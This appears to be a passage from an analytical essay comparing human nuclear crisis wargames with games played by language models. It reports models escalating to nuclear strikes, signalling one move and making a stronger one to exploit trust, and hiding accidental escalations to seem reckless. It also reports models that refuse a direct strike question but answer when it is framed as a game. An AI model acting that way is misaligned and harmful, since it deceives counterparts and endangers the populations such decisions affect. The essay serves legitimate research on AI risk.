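RAND's European games escalated partly because the teams could hardly talk to each other. Averch and Lavin describe other simplifications that probably also encouraged escalation. Small teams lacked expert knowledge in many fields and had little reason to try unfamiliar moves. They also tended to ignore measures with slow or diffuse effects, such as economic pressure, because these seemed unlikely to matter within the game. A player who sees fewer alternatives will think a strike gains more by comparison, which raises $M$.

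The games also left out people who might have objected. Control could do little to represent public opinion except report that it was divided. Officials in a real government sometimes resist, divert or undercut even a president's decision, but a team's orders in a game meet almost no such resistance.

Averch and Lavin did not regard all of this as a fault, because haste, narrow attention and a refusal to look at alternatives are common in real crises too. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy concentrated on Cuba while other officials dealt with the fighting between China and India. The bias towards escalation is therefore probably smaller in games about a sudden crisis than in games about a long war, in which governments have months to try other measures. Averch and Lavin based their judgment on three games and a handful of historical cases, so the size of the bias is unknown.

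#### Players who refuse

Michael Clarke, a British defence academic, told Forces News' *Would you press the nuclear button?* that NATO gamed a war with the Warsaw Pact hundreds of times during the Cold War. He said it was very difficult to make players use nuclear weapons, and some refused even when they had no alternative left. Organisers sometimes fixed the game so that someone had to use them, to see what came next. He gave no figures, but Schelling's trouble with his Berlin players suggests the same reluctance.

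Some players who refuse to use nuclear weapons in a game might use them in office, because it is easier to accept defeat on behalf of an imaginary country. Games may therefore overstate reluctance. Fixing a game so that a nuclear strike occurs has the opposite effect, because someone who later counts the games with nuclear use may include a strike that the players had resisted.

People who rule out nuclear use before a game sometimes change their minds while playing. Anna Nettleship, who manages the Wargaming Network at King's College London, told Forces News about a nuclear expert who said before a game that he would never authorise nuclear use. Six moves into an eight-move game, after the other players had argued their positions, he decided that they had to use nuclear weapons. Nettleship thought the expert had never before felt he had to make a terrible decision. This is one observer's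 story, but it is a good example of Schelling's point, because the expert evidently did not know what he would do until he had played. It also raises doubt about surveys that ask people for general principles.

#### Who chooses the crisis and who keeps the records

RAND named its game series for the severity of their crises. SUPER CRISIS concerned a Soviet invasion of China, INTERMEDIATE concerned Soviet attacks in the Middle East, and LOW LEVEL concerned tension between India and Pakistan. The CIA games that Mandel knew were more about politics than military force and included only foreign governments. The average rate of nuclear use across all these games would mostly reflect what sponsors wanted to study. Sponsors interested in nuclear war raise the rate by asking for crises that lead to it, while those interested in diplomacy lower it.

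The surviving records introduce further selection. Mandel read the transcripts of the Pentagon games as a CIA intern in the 1970s, but they were highly classified, and he based his published analysis on games from RAND, MIT and Yale. From RAND, he used the unclassified games that the corporation thought most worth analysing, and he left out informal trial runs with little documentation. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the archives generally contain full data on moves and motives only if a stenographer sat with the control team. The collection for SIGMA I-64 includes *Sigma I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*, the forms on which archivists list documents they have held back.

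It is hard to know which way selective disclosure biases the evidence. A government might be more reluctant to release records of a game in which a senior official ordered a nuclear attack, which would make officials look too restrained in the archives. Journalists and authors, however, are more interested in games that ended in catastrophe. Only someone with access to the closed files could check whether they differ from the open ones.

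### What the players thought was realistic

Most MIT players found the games absorbing, but that does not necessarily make them realistic. Barringer and Whaley asked former players open questions about which elements were realistic and which were not, then sorted the answers. Of the 148 people who had played senior roles, 82 took part in the survey, and not all of them answered these questions.

| Element | Called it unrealistic (of 74) | Called it realistic (of 62) |
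|---|---|---|
| How Control guided the game | 38 | 8 |
| How teams made decisions | 17 | 18 |
| The scenario | 15 | 16 |
| Communication between teams, or intelligence | 14 and 8 | 14 |
| Choice of players or roles | 12 | 4 |

Another 19 players complained that the games simplified the world or lost the larger picture, while 20 praised the interplay of live strategies. Only six named emotional involvement as a realistic feature. The players were thus divided about decision-making, the part that matters most for nuclear use, but fairly united in distrusting Control. One respondent pointed out that real officials can rarely concentrate on one problem at a time.

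People who had played these games rated their uses in a way that falls between Levine's position and Schelling's. Among research and planning uses, they gave the highest rating, 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, to discovering policy options that nobody had anticipated, which is the purpose Schelling defended. They gave the lowest ratings, 3.4, to testing hypotheses about international relations and to working out how other countries would probably react to American policy.

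Bloomfield, who ran the games, acknowledged that an institution evaluating its own method might favour it. The people who accepted his invitations were probably also more interested in gaming than those who declined. But 40 percent of the interviewees could not name any general type of crisis to which their experience would apply, so they were at least somewhat critical.

### Games beside real decisions

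One argument for the games' external validity is that their teams resemble the groups that make decisions in a real crisis. In Cold War crises, a few senior people tended to make decisions in place of the ordinary bureaucracy. Averch and Lavin note that American decisions in a crisis usually fall to an improvised group of political and military advisers, which is not very different from a Blue team.

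Vietnam allows a comparison between how officials played and what their government did. Senior officials, including John McNaughton, an aide to Robert McNamara, played the SIGMA games in 1964, according to Mandel. In the game held after Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution that August, the teams ruled out an American nuclear attack and the simulated war became a quagmire, according to Nautilus' *Let's Play War*. In the real war, the United States began sustained bombing in 1965, did not use nuclear weapons, and failed to defeat the North. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) calls the games a "chillingly accurate forecast".

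They seem to have been right about the war. But few people in 1964 expected the United States to use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, so correctly forecasting that it wouldn't is only weak evidence that games predict nuclear decisions well.

Games and real crises also influence each other. According to Schneider, in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, officials in the Vietnam games often referred to lessons from the Cuban missile crisis. This was particularly true of McNamara's young civilian advisers, who had also absorbed Schelling's ideas. Some agreement between the games and later policy may come from officials applying the same lessons in both. Mandel thought that a game can reflect officials' distorted images of other countries, because people bring deep-seated beliefs into any setting. He attributed distorted decision-making mainly to the structures in which officials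 normally worked, which a game replaces. If he is right, a game is a better guide to what officials believe about an enemy than to how their government would act.

Russia's war in Ukraine is a harder test because it resembles the situations in which many players have used nuclear weapons. Russia's first plan of attack failed, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Seventeen months into the full-scale invasion, Costlow (2023), in *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, criticized officials and journalists for explaining why Russia might escalate but seldom why it might not. He lists reasons for a state to hold back against a non-nuclear opponent. Nuclear use might bring other countries into the war, drive away the state's allies, look like weakness, encourage hostile states to build nuclear weapons, or be out of proportion to the war's political aims.

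Most of these resemble reasons that Cold War players gave, and Costlow also doubts that moral objections would weigh heavily in Moscow or Beijing. But he relied on strategic literature, much of it from the Cold War, and had no record of what Russian leaders said to one another, so we cannot confirm from his list that they held back for the same reasons as the players.

Nor does Russia's restraint show that games exaggerate. Suppose that a nuclear power in a certain kind of crisis uses nuclear weapons with probability $q$. The chance that nobody uses them in $n$ such crises is

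$$(1-q)^n$$

if the crises are independent. In the Taiwan games, China teams used nuclear weapons in seven of the twelve games where their invasion was failing. If real leaders did so at that rate, one war without nuclear use would have a 42 percent chance and two would have a 17 percent chance. It would take four to bring the chance below 5 percent. If the true rate were Pauly's two in 26, it would take 38.

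Michaels found only a few cases that come close, and they are not independent, because each government knows that the earlier ones did not use nuclear weapons and may feel bound by their example. Even a long enough record could show only whether players hold back as often as leaders do, not whether they do so for the same reasons. Players could hold back because a colleague is taking notes, for example.

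## What do language models do in similar games?

Organisers who could not get people to use nuclear weapons could replace them with automated players. In the 1980s RAND built such players, called Sam on the American side and Ivan on the Soviet side, which chose their moves by following written rules. Human reluctance would have been a natural reason to build them, given the trouble that Schelling and Clarke describe, but it isn't clear that it was RAND's reason. Automated players also solve a problem that Jones conceded about crisis games, because they need not learn from one game to the next and can replay the same crisis as often as a researcher likes.

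Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, cite Emery's history of RAND's games, which found that when the American military first replaced human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also included more nuclear use. They add that the assumed explanation is that computers lack moral values and empathy. For a program that follows rules, there is a simpler explanation. Someone has to write down the conditions under which Sam, the program playing the United States, fires, so its strikes reflect what the programmers thought a president would do.

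Nobody writes such a rule for a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers therefore have to run the games to find out what the model will do.

### Experts and simulated experts

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to people and to language models. The human players were 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts from universities, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and government. Each team played the US National Security Council in a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to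 plan a response.

The researchers ran the simulated games with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. A single model received the briefing and a description of six players, wrote out their discussion, and chose the team's actions. Each model played 80 games in each configuration. The simulated teams never played against the human teams.

The teams could choose from 21 actions. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models behaved less like the human teams by this measure. With 48 human teams, the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences, so these counts don't establish that the models and humans chose those actions equally often.

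The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often to use the AI weapon, but only for targeting. In the second, all three favoured a surge in defence production. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational. It fired at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that simulated responses "can be more aggressive", which is more cautious than some later summaries of their work.

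One comparison between the moves suggests that the models were more likely than human teams to take aggressive actions after de-escalatory ones. Among human teams that took de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65 percent took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The human estimate is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the gap for GPT-4 could be chance.

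The simulated discussions were poor, with players who made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. Still, longer discussions made the simulated teams more aggressive, measured as aggressive actions minus de-escalatory ones. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, while GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive than the human teams.

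#### Pacifists and sociopaths

Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether the models' play depended on who the imaginary players were. They varied the players' professions, ages and genders and found no significant difference. They then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and again found no significant difference in either move for any of the three models.

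This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to replace a human game with a simulated one. The Cold War files are interesting largely because of the individual players, such as Walt Rostow talking over his team or a lone player proposing a bomb on Vietnam. A model that plays a team of pacifists like a team of sociopaths cannot reproduce such differences between people. A simulated set of 80 teams may also vary much less than 80 human teams would, since one model writes every part.

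The experts could choose anything from diplomacy and sanctions to conventional strikes or an invasion, so the comparison covers only aggression below the nuclear threshold. Rivera and colleagues gave models a nuclear option in another 2024 study. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model in that study escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally took a violent or nuclear action.

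### A tournament between models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a game around the option to use nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, with no human players, between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Alpha's president is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak. Beta's premier is experienced, dramatic and unpredictable.

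Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then produced a signal (what it claimed it would do) and an action (what it did), which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time.

#### The menu

Payne adapted his list of 30 actions from the escalation ladder that Herman Kahn published in 1965. The list runs from complete surrender through smaller concessions, sanctions and conventional war to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers from −95 to 1,000 that Payne assigned to them for his own scoring.

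| Value | Option | Does the attacker strike the enemy with a nuclear weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| 125 to 350 | Signalling, forward deployment, a demonstration, a threat against forces | No |
| 450 | Limited use against a military target | Yes |
| 575 and 725 | A strike on a homeland base; several tactical strikes | Yes |
| 850 and 950 | A threat against cities; a final warning | No |
| 1,000 | Attack on the capital and population centres | Yes |

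The ladder is therefore not a simple scale from less to more nuclear use, because two of the highest rungs are threats.

#### What the rules reward

The game scores a single quantity, the balance of territory $T$, which stands for strategic advantage in general. In each turn the side that chose the higher rung gains ground in proportion to the gap:

$$\Delta T \propto a_A - a_B$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the values of Alpha's and Beta's actions. Payne adjusts this for the kinds of weapon involved. A side wins outright when the balance reaches 5 in its favour.

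Under this rule, Alpha and Beta each gain more ground by escalating further, whatever the other does. This is nearly the structure of von Neumann's table, and Payne compares the game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Escalation has drawbacks, since fighting wears down both sides' forces and the game ends in mutual destruction if both choose strategic nuclear war in the same turn. But civilian deaths do not lower either side's score.

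Another rule gives players a reason to cross the nuclear threshold. Until someone uses a nuclear weapon, threats against cities count toward territory only as much as ordinary nuclear threats, which are worth 350. After that, they count in full. Payne meant this to preserve the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war, but it also lets a player make later threats against cities more valuable by launching a small strike.

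The game has no peaceful ending either. It stops when one side wins on territory or surrenders, when both are destroyed, or when the turns run out. Payne's players had no way to agree on anything like the phased withdrawal that ended some of the Taiwan games.

These rules bear on one of Payne's most quoted findings, that no model chose any of the eight available concessions in the whole tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting line, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of decisions. He finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that a concession lost territory and gained nothing in return. The models saw the results of all earlier turns, so they could have learned this.

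### How many games went nuclear?

Accounts of the tournament differ on nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reported that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. Another figure in circulation, about three quarters, measures something else. The preprint's definitions explain most of the confusion.

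| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 95% of games | At least one side reached 450 or above |
| 95% of games | Both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons |
| 76% of games | At least one side reached 850 or above |
| 25% of 268 actions | The opponent de-escalated after an action at 125 or above |
| 18% | The opponent de-escalated after an action at 450 or above |
| 14% (4 of 28) | The same, in a table in the appendix |

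Payne treats the first row as tactical nuclear use, so Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* described a detonation in 20 of 21 games. But the row also includes games in which a side jumped straight to a threat against cities and nobody fired. Payne notes that a state made such a threat before any nuclear use three times. If those are the only cases, nuclear weapons were used in 17 to 20 of the 21 games, or 81 to 95 percent, which is still a very high rate.

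In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in an alliance crisis for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The share of sides that used nuclear weapons was lower than the share of games with nuclear use, because a game counts if even one side uses them. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself.

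| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Across the 21 games, 32 of 42 sides (76 percent) reached 450. The rate per decision was far lower. Of about 616 decisions that were followed by another turn, the appendix lists 28 in which a model chose 450 or above, which is less than 5 percent. Games averaged nearly 16 turns, so each side had many chances to cross the threshold once.

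The de-escalation figures are less settled. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) told general readers that opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the preprint, that figure covers every nuclear-level action, including signalling, and the rate after an action at 450 or above is 18 percent. The appendix gives 14 percent for what looks like the same measure, and Payne doesn't reconcile the two. The appendix also counts comeback victories as 8 of 21 games in one place and as twelve games, or 35 percent, in another. The second count implies about 34 games, so some of the appendix's figures may come from a different set of games. All three de-escalation rates support Payne's conclusion that nuclear action rarely made an opponent back down, though in this game backing down meant losing territory immediately.

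The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenario. Payne's tournament contains no such comparison because no humans played in it.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 on one of its six sides and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 on all eight sides and won six of eight games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven in how often it reached 450 would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

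Claude Sonnet 4 escalated about as far in games with a deadline as in open-ended ones, but it won all six open-ended games against the other models and only two of the six with a deadline. It had learned to treat GPT-5.2 as passive, and in one twelve-turn game it was close to total victory when GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in more than the deadline. Two of the four also described a threat to the nation's existence. One includes intelligence reports that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear strike and states that whoever strikes first will probably survive. The other warns that defeat means the end of the regime and the nation's independence, mentions the nuclear taboo, and adds that "all options must be considered". A player that turns to nuclear weapons after reading such a briefing may be doing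 what the briefing suggests.

The fairest test is a scenario about rare earth minerals in which the nation's survival is not at stake. Whoever holds more territory after fifteen turns wins the entire mining concession. GPT-5.2 played it twice against other models, and it used nuclear weapons and won both times. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that there was "no future turn to recover". Two games are a small sample, but they suggest that a deadline with a winner-takes-all rule can be enough to lead a model to use nuclear weapons.

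Reddie and Goldblum had looked for a similar effect in the last round of SIGNAL and found little of it. Half of Payne's deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline, and the rest ended at or near it.

### Signals and accidents

Payne separated signals from actions to study deception. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced in 72 and 75 percent of turns respectively, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 50 percent. Claude's consistency varied with the stakes. Below a value of 200, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but from 200 to 500 they went further than announced in 70 percent of cases. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The pattern fits that reading, but a model that chose its signal first and then reasoned its way to a stronger action would produce a similar pattern.

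It is also unclear what a signal could achieve. According to one appendix, signals were the only way to communicate within a turn. According to another, the opponent saw them only in the following turn, along with the action itself. If so, a signal could not have warned the opponent in time. As with the formal notes in RAND's European games, players had few other ways to find out what the opponent meant.

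The simulation also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing any nuclear-level action with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the player who had chosen the action was told that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war took place three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. That was Gemini, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities.

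Something similar happened in BETA, where Control's ruling started the strategic war. Accidents could also have turned threats into limited strikes, since a side that chose a threat at 350 was only one rung below nuclear use. Payne does not report how many of the crossings at 450 began this way.

None of the models told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompt suggested that they consider doing so. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both wrote that an accident might help them by making them look reckless. The opposing models, which could not know that the escalation was accidental, attributed it to their opponent's character.

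### A game in which the models found a way out

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, had turned into a military crisis. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. League and Dawson had read Rivera's and Payne's studies and expected escalation. Over several turns the two sides avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations.

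League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The sides avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

| Version | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; players set their own goals | No war, some nuclear demonstrations |
| 2 | Red gained tactical nuclear weapons | No war, no demonstrations |
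| 3 | Red had to settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |

They ran each version only a few times, so the second result does not prove that tactical weapons make no difference, but it is consistent with the findings on low-yield weapons in SIGNAL and the Taiwan games.

League and Dawson say their game lacked two things that Payne's had, goals and a menu of moves, and that they do not know which one mattered. In their third version, players still wrote their own moves and used nuclear weapons, so nuclear use does not require a menu that lists a nuclear strike, though such a menu may make it more frequent. If Red kept its new tactical weapons in that version, the result does not show whether Red would have fired without them, since nobody seems to have tried the objective on its own.

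Models given an objective don't always use nuclear weapons, either. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a scenario about an alliance without using them. Under the same scoring rule, Claude used them by the fourth turn when it played itself. The scenarios differed, but players in both were under pressure not to look weak.

In the simulations discussed in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, models that used nuclear weapons usually chose limited strikes on military targets, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining under heavy damage. In both the simulations and the author's tabletop exercises, nuclear use was most plausible when the stakes were "critical but not existential". Payne's models also mostly stopped short of all-out war, but every game they played against a rival produced a winner, and most ended in a knockout. This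 difference probably comes from Payne's rules, which scored territory until one side won.

### Newer models

Newer versions quickly replaced Payne's three models, as he expected. He wrote in February 2026 that some follow-up work was under way, but no rerun of his tournament with newer models seems to have appeared. The evidence on later models comes from other games.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game in which eight models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played out a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Escalation in this game meant military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or leaving the alliance, and none of these was a nuclear move. All eight models escalated more often when the researchers primed them with coercion. Framing the crisis in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. The behavior of newer models thus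 still depends on how a researcher describes the situation. Reminders of norms had a similar effect on people in Carpenter and Montgomery's survey.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a design closer to the nuclear question. Two nations compete for a resource over ten rounds, and in each round both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons. Level 10 destroys the opponent, wins the game and cannot provoke retaliation. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds as a steady escalation and asked nine models to decide only the last. They varied only the language of the prompt, and the paper's full title implies that models were less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when prompted in Japanese.

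This design removes the fear of retaliation, which was present in most of the human games. In the inequality for Pauly's five explanations, $p$ is zero, so if a model still holds back, something else must explain it. But the script fixes a history of escalation that the model did not choose, and precedent and reputation cannot matter in the last round because nothing follows it.

Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in conversation is therefore poor evidence of how it will play. Some human players also refuse to fire, but they do so during the game.

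*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to crises over the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control, where restraint might be one of a government's goals.

### People and models in the same game

In all these studies, models play against models or against a script. Governments are more likely to give an official a model as an adviser than to let the model decide, so it would be more useful to study games that people and models play together. Few such games exist. In Lamparth and colleagues' human games, the AI was a weapon on a ship, and in the crisis games behind CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, it was a capability that states had to different degrees. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to affect how risky escalation seemed but would change how states choose their responses. For example, a state attacking an enemy's algorithms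 would have to avoid blinding the enemy so badly that an automatic retaliation system took over.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes experimental wargames to study how AI decision support would affect a nuclear crisis. These could follow the design of the cyber game that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran. All teams would face the same crisis, but some could receive advice from a language model, some the same advice from a human staff officer, and some none. The results would show whether hawkish advice sways a cabinet or whether the cabinet overrules it after hours of argument.

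### Why do the models escalate?

In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who also worked on SIGNAL, blamed the models' training text. They wrote that the writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" (quoted in League and Dawson), while reasoning about de-escalation is relatively rare. Payne's transcripts are consistent with this, since the models wrote about escalation ladders and credibility and discussed tactical strikes as a usable tool, much as Cold War strategists did.

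But some of that language came from the prompts. In Payne's games, the declining side fought to protect its global credibility, which he counts as strong support for a theory about rising and declining powers. The prompt for those scenarios called that side a declining hegemon and told it that backing down would set off challenges around the world. Training text also cannot easily explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 played the same scenarios so differently, since the companies presumably trained them on much of the same public writing.

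Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games to a later stage of training, in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer cautious and harmless answers. He suggests that this training sets a high threshold for violence, which a deadline can overcome, and that it still influenced the choice of targets. When GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes in the regime survival scenario, it specified military targets and avoided population centres. He concedes that an outsider cannot prove this explanation, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training and the models may differ for other reasons. The refusals that disappeared once the question became a game fit his account, since they also suggest that restraint depends on how a request is presented.

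Payne also suggests that the models lack fear. Human reluctance may rest partly on images of Hiroshima and dread of what would follow, which a model can describe without feeling. Emery gave a similar reason for the difference between RAND's two games. As evidence, Payne points out that the models wrote about nuclear use in purely practical terms and showed little horror. That is weak evidence, because the American officials in Pauly's games rarely mentioned ethics either, yet they were more reluctant than Payne's models to use nuclear weapons.

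The models cited concern for reputation, as the officials did, but reached the opposite decision. Leaders played by the models treated the fear of looking weak as a reason to escalate, as the principals did in the Baltic game. Four of the seven scenario prompts encouraged this by warning that a player who backed down or was defeated would lose allies or standing. None of the seven mentioned what allies would think of a government that used nuclear weapons first.

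League and Dawson hypothesize that a game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, cause the escalation. Their evidence comes from a change they made themselves, but in only a few runs. The hypothesis also fits Payne's scoring rule and the effect of his deadlines. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models with the same objective behaved so differently. The two explanations may also combine, since models could learn the moves from strategic writing and use them because they are told to win.

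These explanations predict different results. To test them, a researcher could take one model and one crisis, and vary whether the player has an order to win and whether it picks from a menu or writes its own move. Another version could let both sides end the game by agreement. If disposition matters most, the model would use nuclear weapons at a similar rate in every version, whereas if objectives matter most, it would use them much less when it could set its own objectives. Running each version a hundred times with senior officials would take decades, but running them with models would mostly take computing time.

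## Can human play serve as a baseline for judging AI?

A human baseline is a measurement of how people behave on a task, used to judge an AI system on the same task. In King's College London's announcement of his tournament, Payne contrasted his models with the taboo that has held among human decision-makers since 1945. But those decision-makers were governing real countries, while his models were playing a game with points for territory. Records of people playing crisis games should be a closer match. Payne writes that AI simulation is useful for strategic analysis "only if properly calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning".

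### What a fair comparison requires

For a fair comparison, people and models should play the same role in the same scenario and choose from the same options, with the same rule or umpire deciding the results. They should have the same number of turns and the same information about when the game will end. If the human players are a cabinet that has to reach agreement, the models should have to reach agreement too. Both sides need enough runs to rule out chance.

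*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided. It therefore repeats each scenario and shuffles the order of the answers. Because a result from one prompt may not hold for another, a fair comparison between models and human players would use several prompts.

The other is the umpire. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, which Stanford HAI describes as running without human oversight, a language model also worked out the consequences of the players' actions. If such a game escalates, the cause may be the players or the umpire. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) addresses a related problem by borrowing adjudication practices from traditional wargaming to improve evaluations in which one AI system grades another.

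The table checks three comparisons against these conditions. Only the first is a study that its designers planned as a comparison.

| Condition | Lamparth and colleagues: experts and models | Pauly's games and Payne's tournament | Taiwan games and Payne's tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Same | Different | Different |
| Moves on offer | Same 21 actions | Written orders; 30 listed options | Military orders; 30 listed options |
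| Role | Same, National Security Council | Governments; single leaders | Theatre commanders; single leaders |
| Adjudication | Same, and the second move did not depend on the first | Control's judgment; scoring formula | Umpires with probability tables; scoring formula |
| Time | People argued; models wrote about 1,050 words per move | Usually three or four moves; up to 40 turns | Weeks of simulated war; up to 40 turns |
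| Groups | 48 teams; one model writing all six players | Teams of officials and experts; three models | 85 experts; three models |
| Runs | 48; 80 per configuration | 26; 21 | 15; 21 |
| Nuclear option | No | Yes | Yes |

The study by Lamparth and colleagues meets most of the conditions, but its players could not use nuclear weapons. The comparisons that include nuclear weapons meet almost none of them, so nobody can yet say how much more willing models are than people to use nuclear weapons in the same game.

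Running the models more often would not solve this. Suppose 10 percent of human teams use nuclear weapons in some game and 30 percent of simulated teams do. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{48} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{80}} \approx 0.067$$

or nearly 7 percentage points. Unlimited model runs would remove the second term and leave an error of about 4 points, which only more human teams could reduce. About 60 teams on each side would usually be enough to detect a gap of this size.

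The cyber game that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran would be a good place to start, since its list of actions includes nuclear use and it needs no opponent or umpire. A researcher could give models the same handouts and ask for the same response plans. The human and model games would then differ mostly in who was playing and how they deliberated.

### Two games in 26

Until somebody runs such a study, the best-known numbers are Pauly's and Payne's. Players used nuclear weapons in two of Pauly's 26 games, or 7.7 percent. To find out which underlying rates are compatible with that count, treat the games as independent draws with the same probability of nuclear use. The upper end of an exact 95 percent interval is the rate $p_U$ at which two or fewer nuclear games would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

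$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{26}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{26-k} = 0.025$$

The lower end is the rate at which two or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving for both ends gives an interval from about 1 to 25 percent.

Pauly's count covers use by either side. In the BETA game that he described in detail, the American team fired first. If that was the only game in which Americans used nuclear weapons, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 20 percent. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. With no nuclear use in 26 games, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit would be

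$$1 - 0.05^{1/26} \approx 0.11$$

so a true rate of one game in ten could still produce 26 peaceful games.

| Games | Nuclear use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pauly's Cold War games | 2 of 26 | 1% to 25% |
| Taiwan games in which China's invasion was failing | 7 of 12 | 28% to 85% |
| Payne's tournament, lowest count | 17 of 21 | 58% to 95% |
| Payne's tournament, highest count | 20 of 21 | 76% to 99.9% |

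Payne's intervals lie entirely above Pauly's, whichever count one accepts for the tournament, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the second row, from the failing invasions, also records human play, and its interval overlaps with Payne's. Those teams were already losing a war, while some of Pauly's players had little reason to consider a strike. The models therefore look far more dangerous than people if Pauly's games are the baseline, but the evidence of a difference is much weaker if the failing invasions are.

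#### How much could the length of the game explain?

A long game gives players more chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models chose 450 or above, the level he counts as nuclear use, in about 4.5 percent of decisions. If that rate applied equally to every decision, the chance that a game with $d$ decisions would go nuclear would be

$$1 - (1-0.045)^d$$

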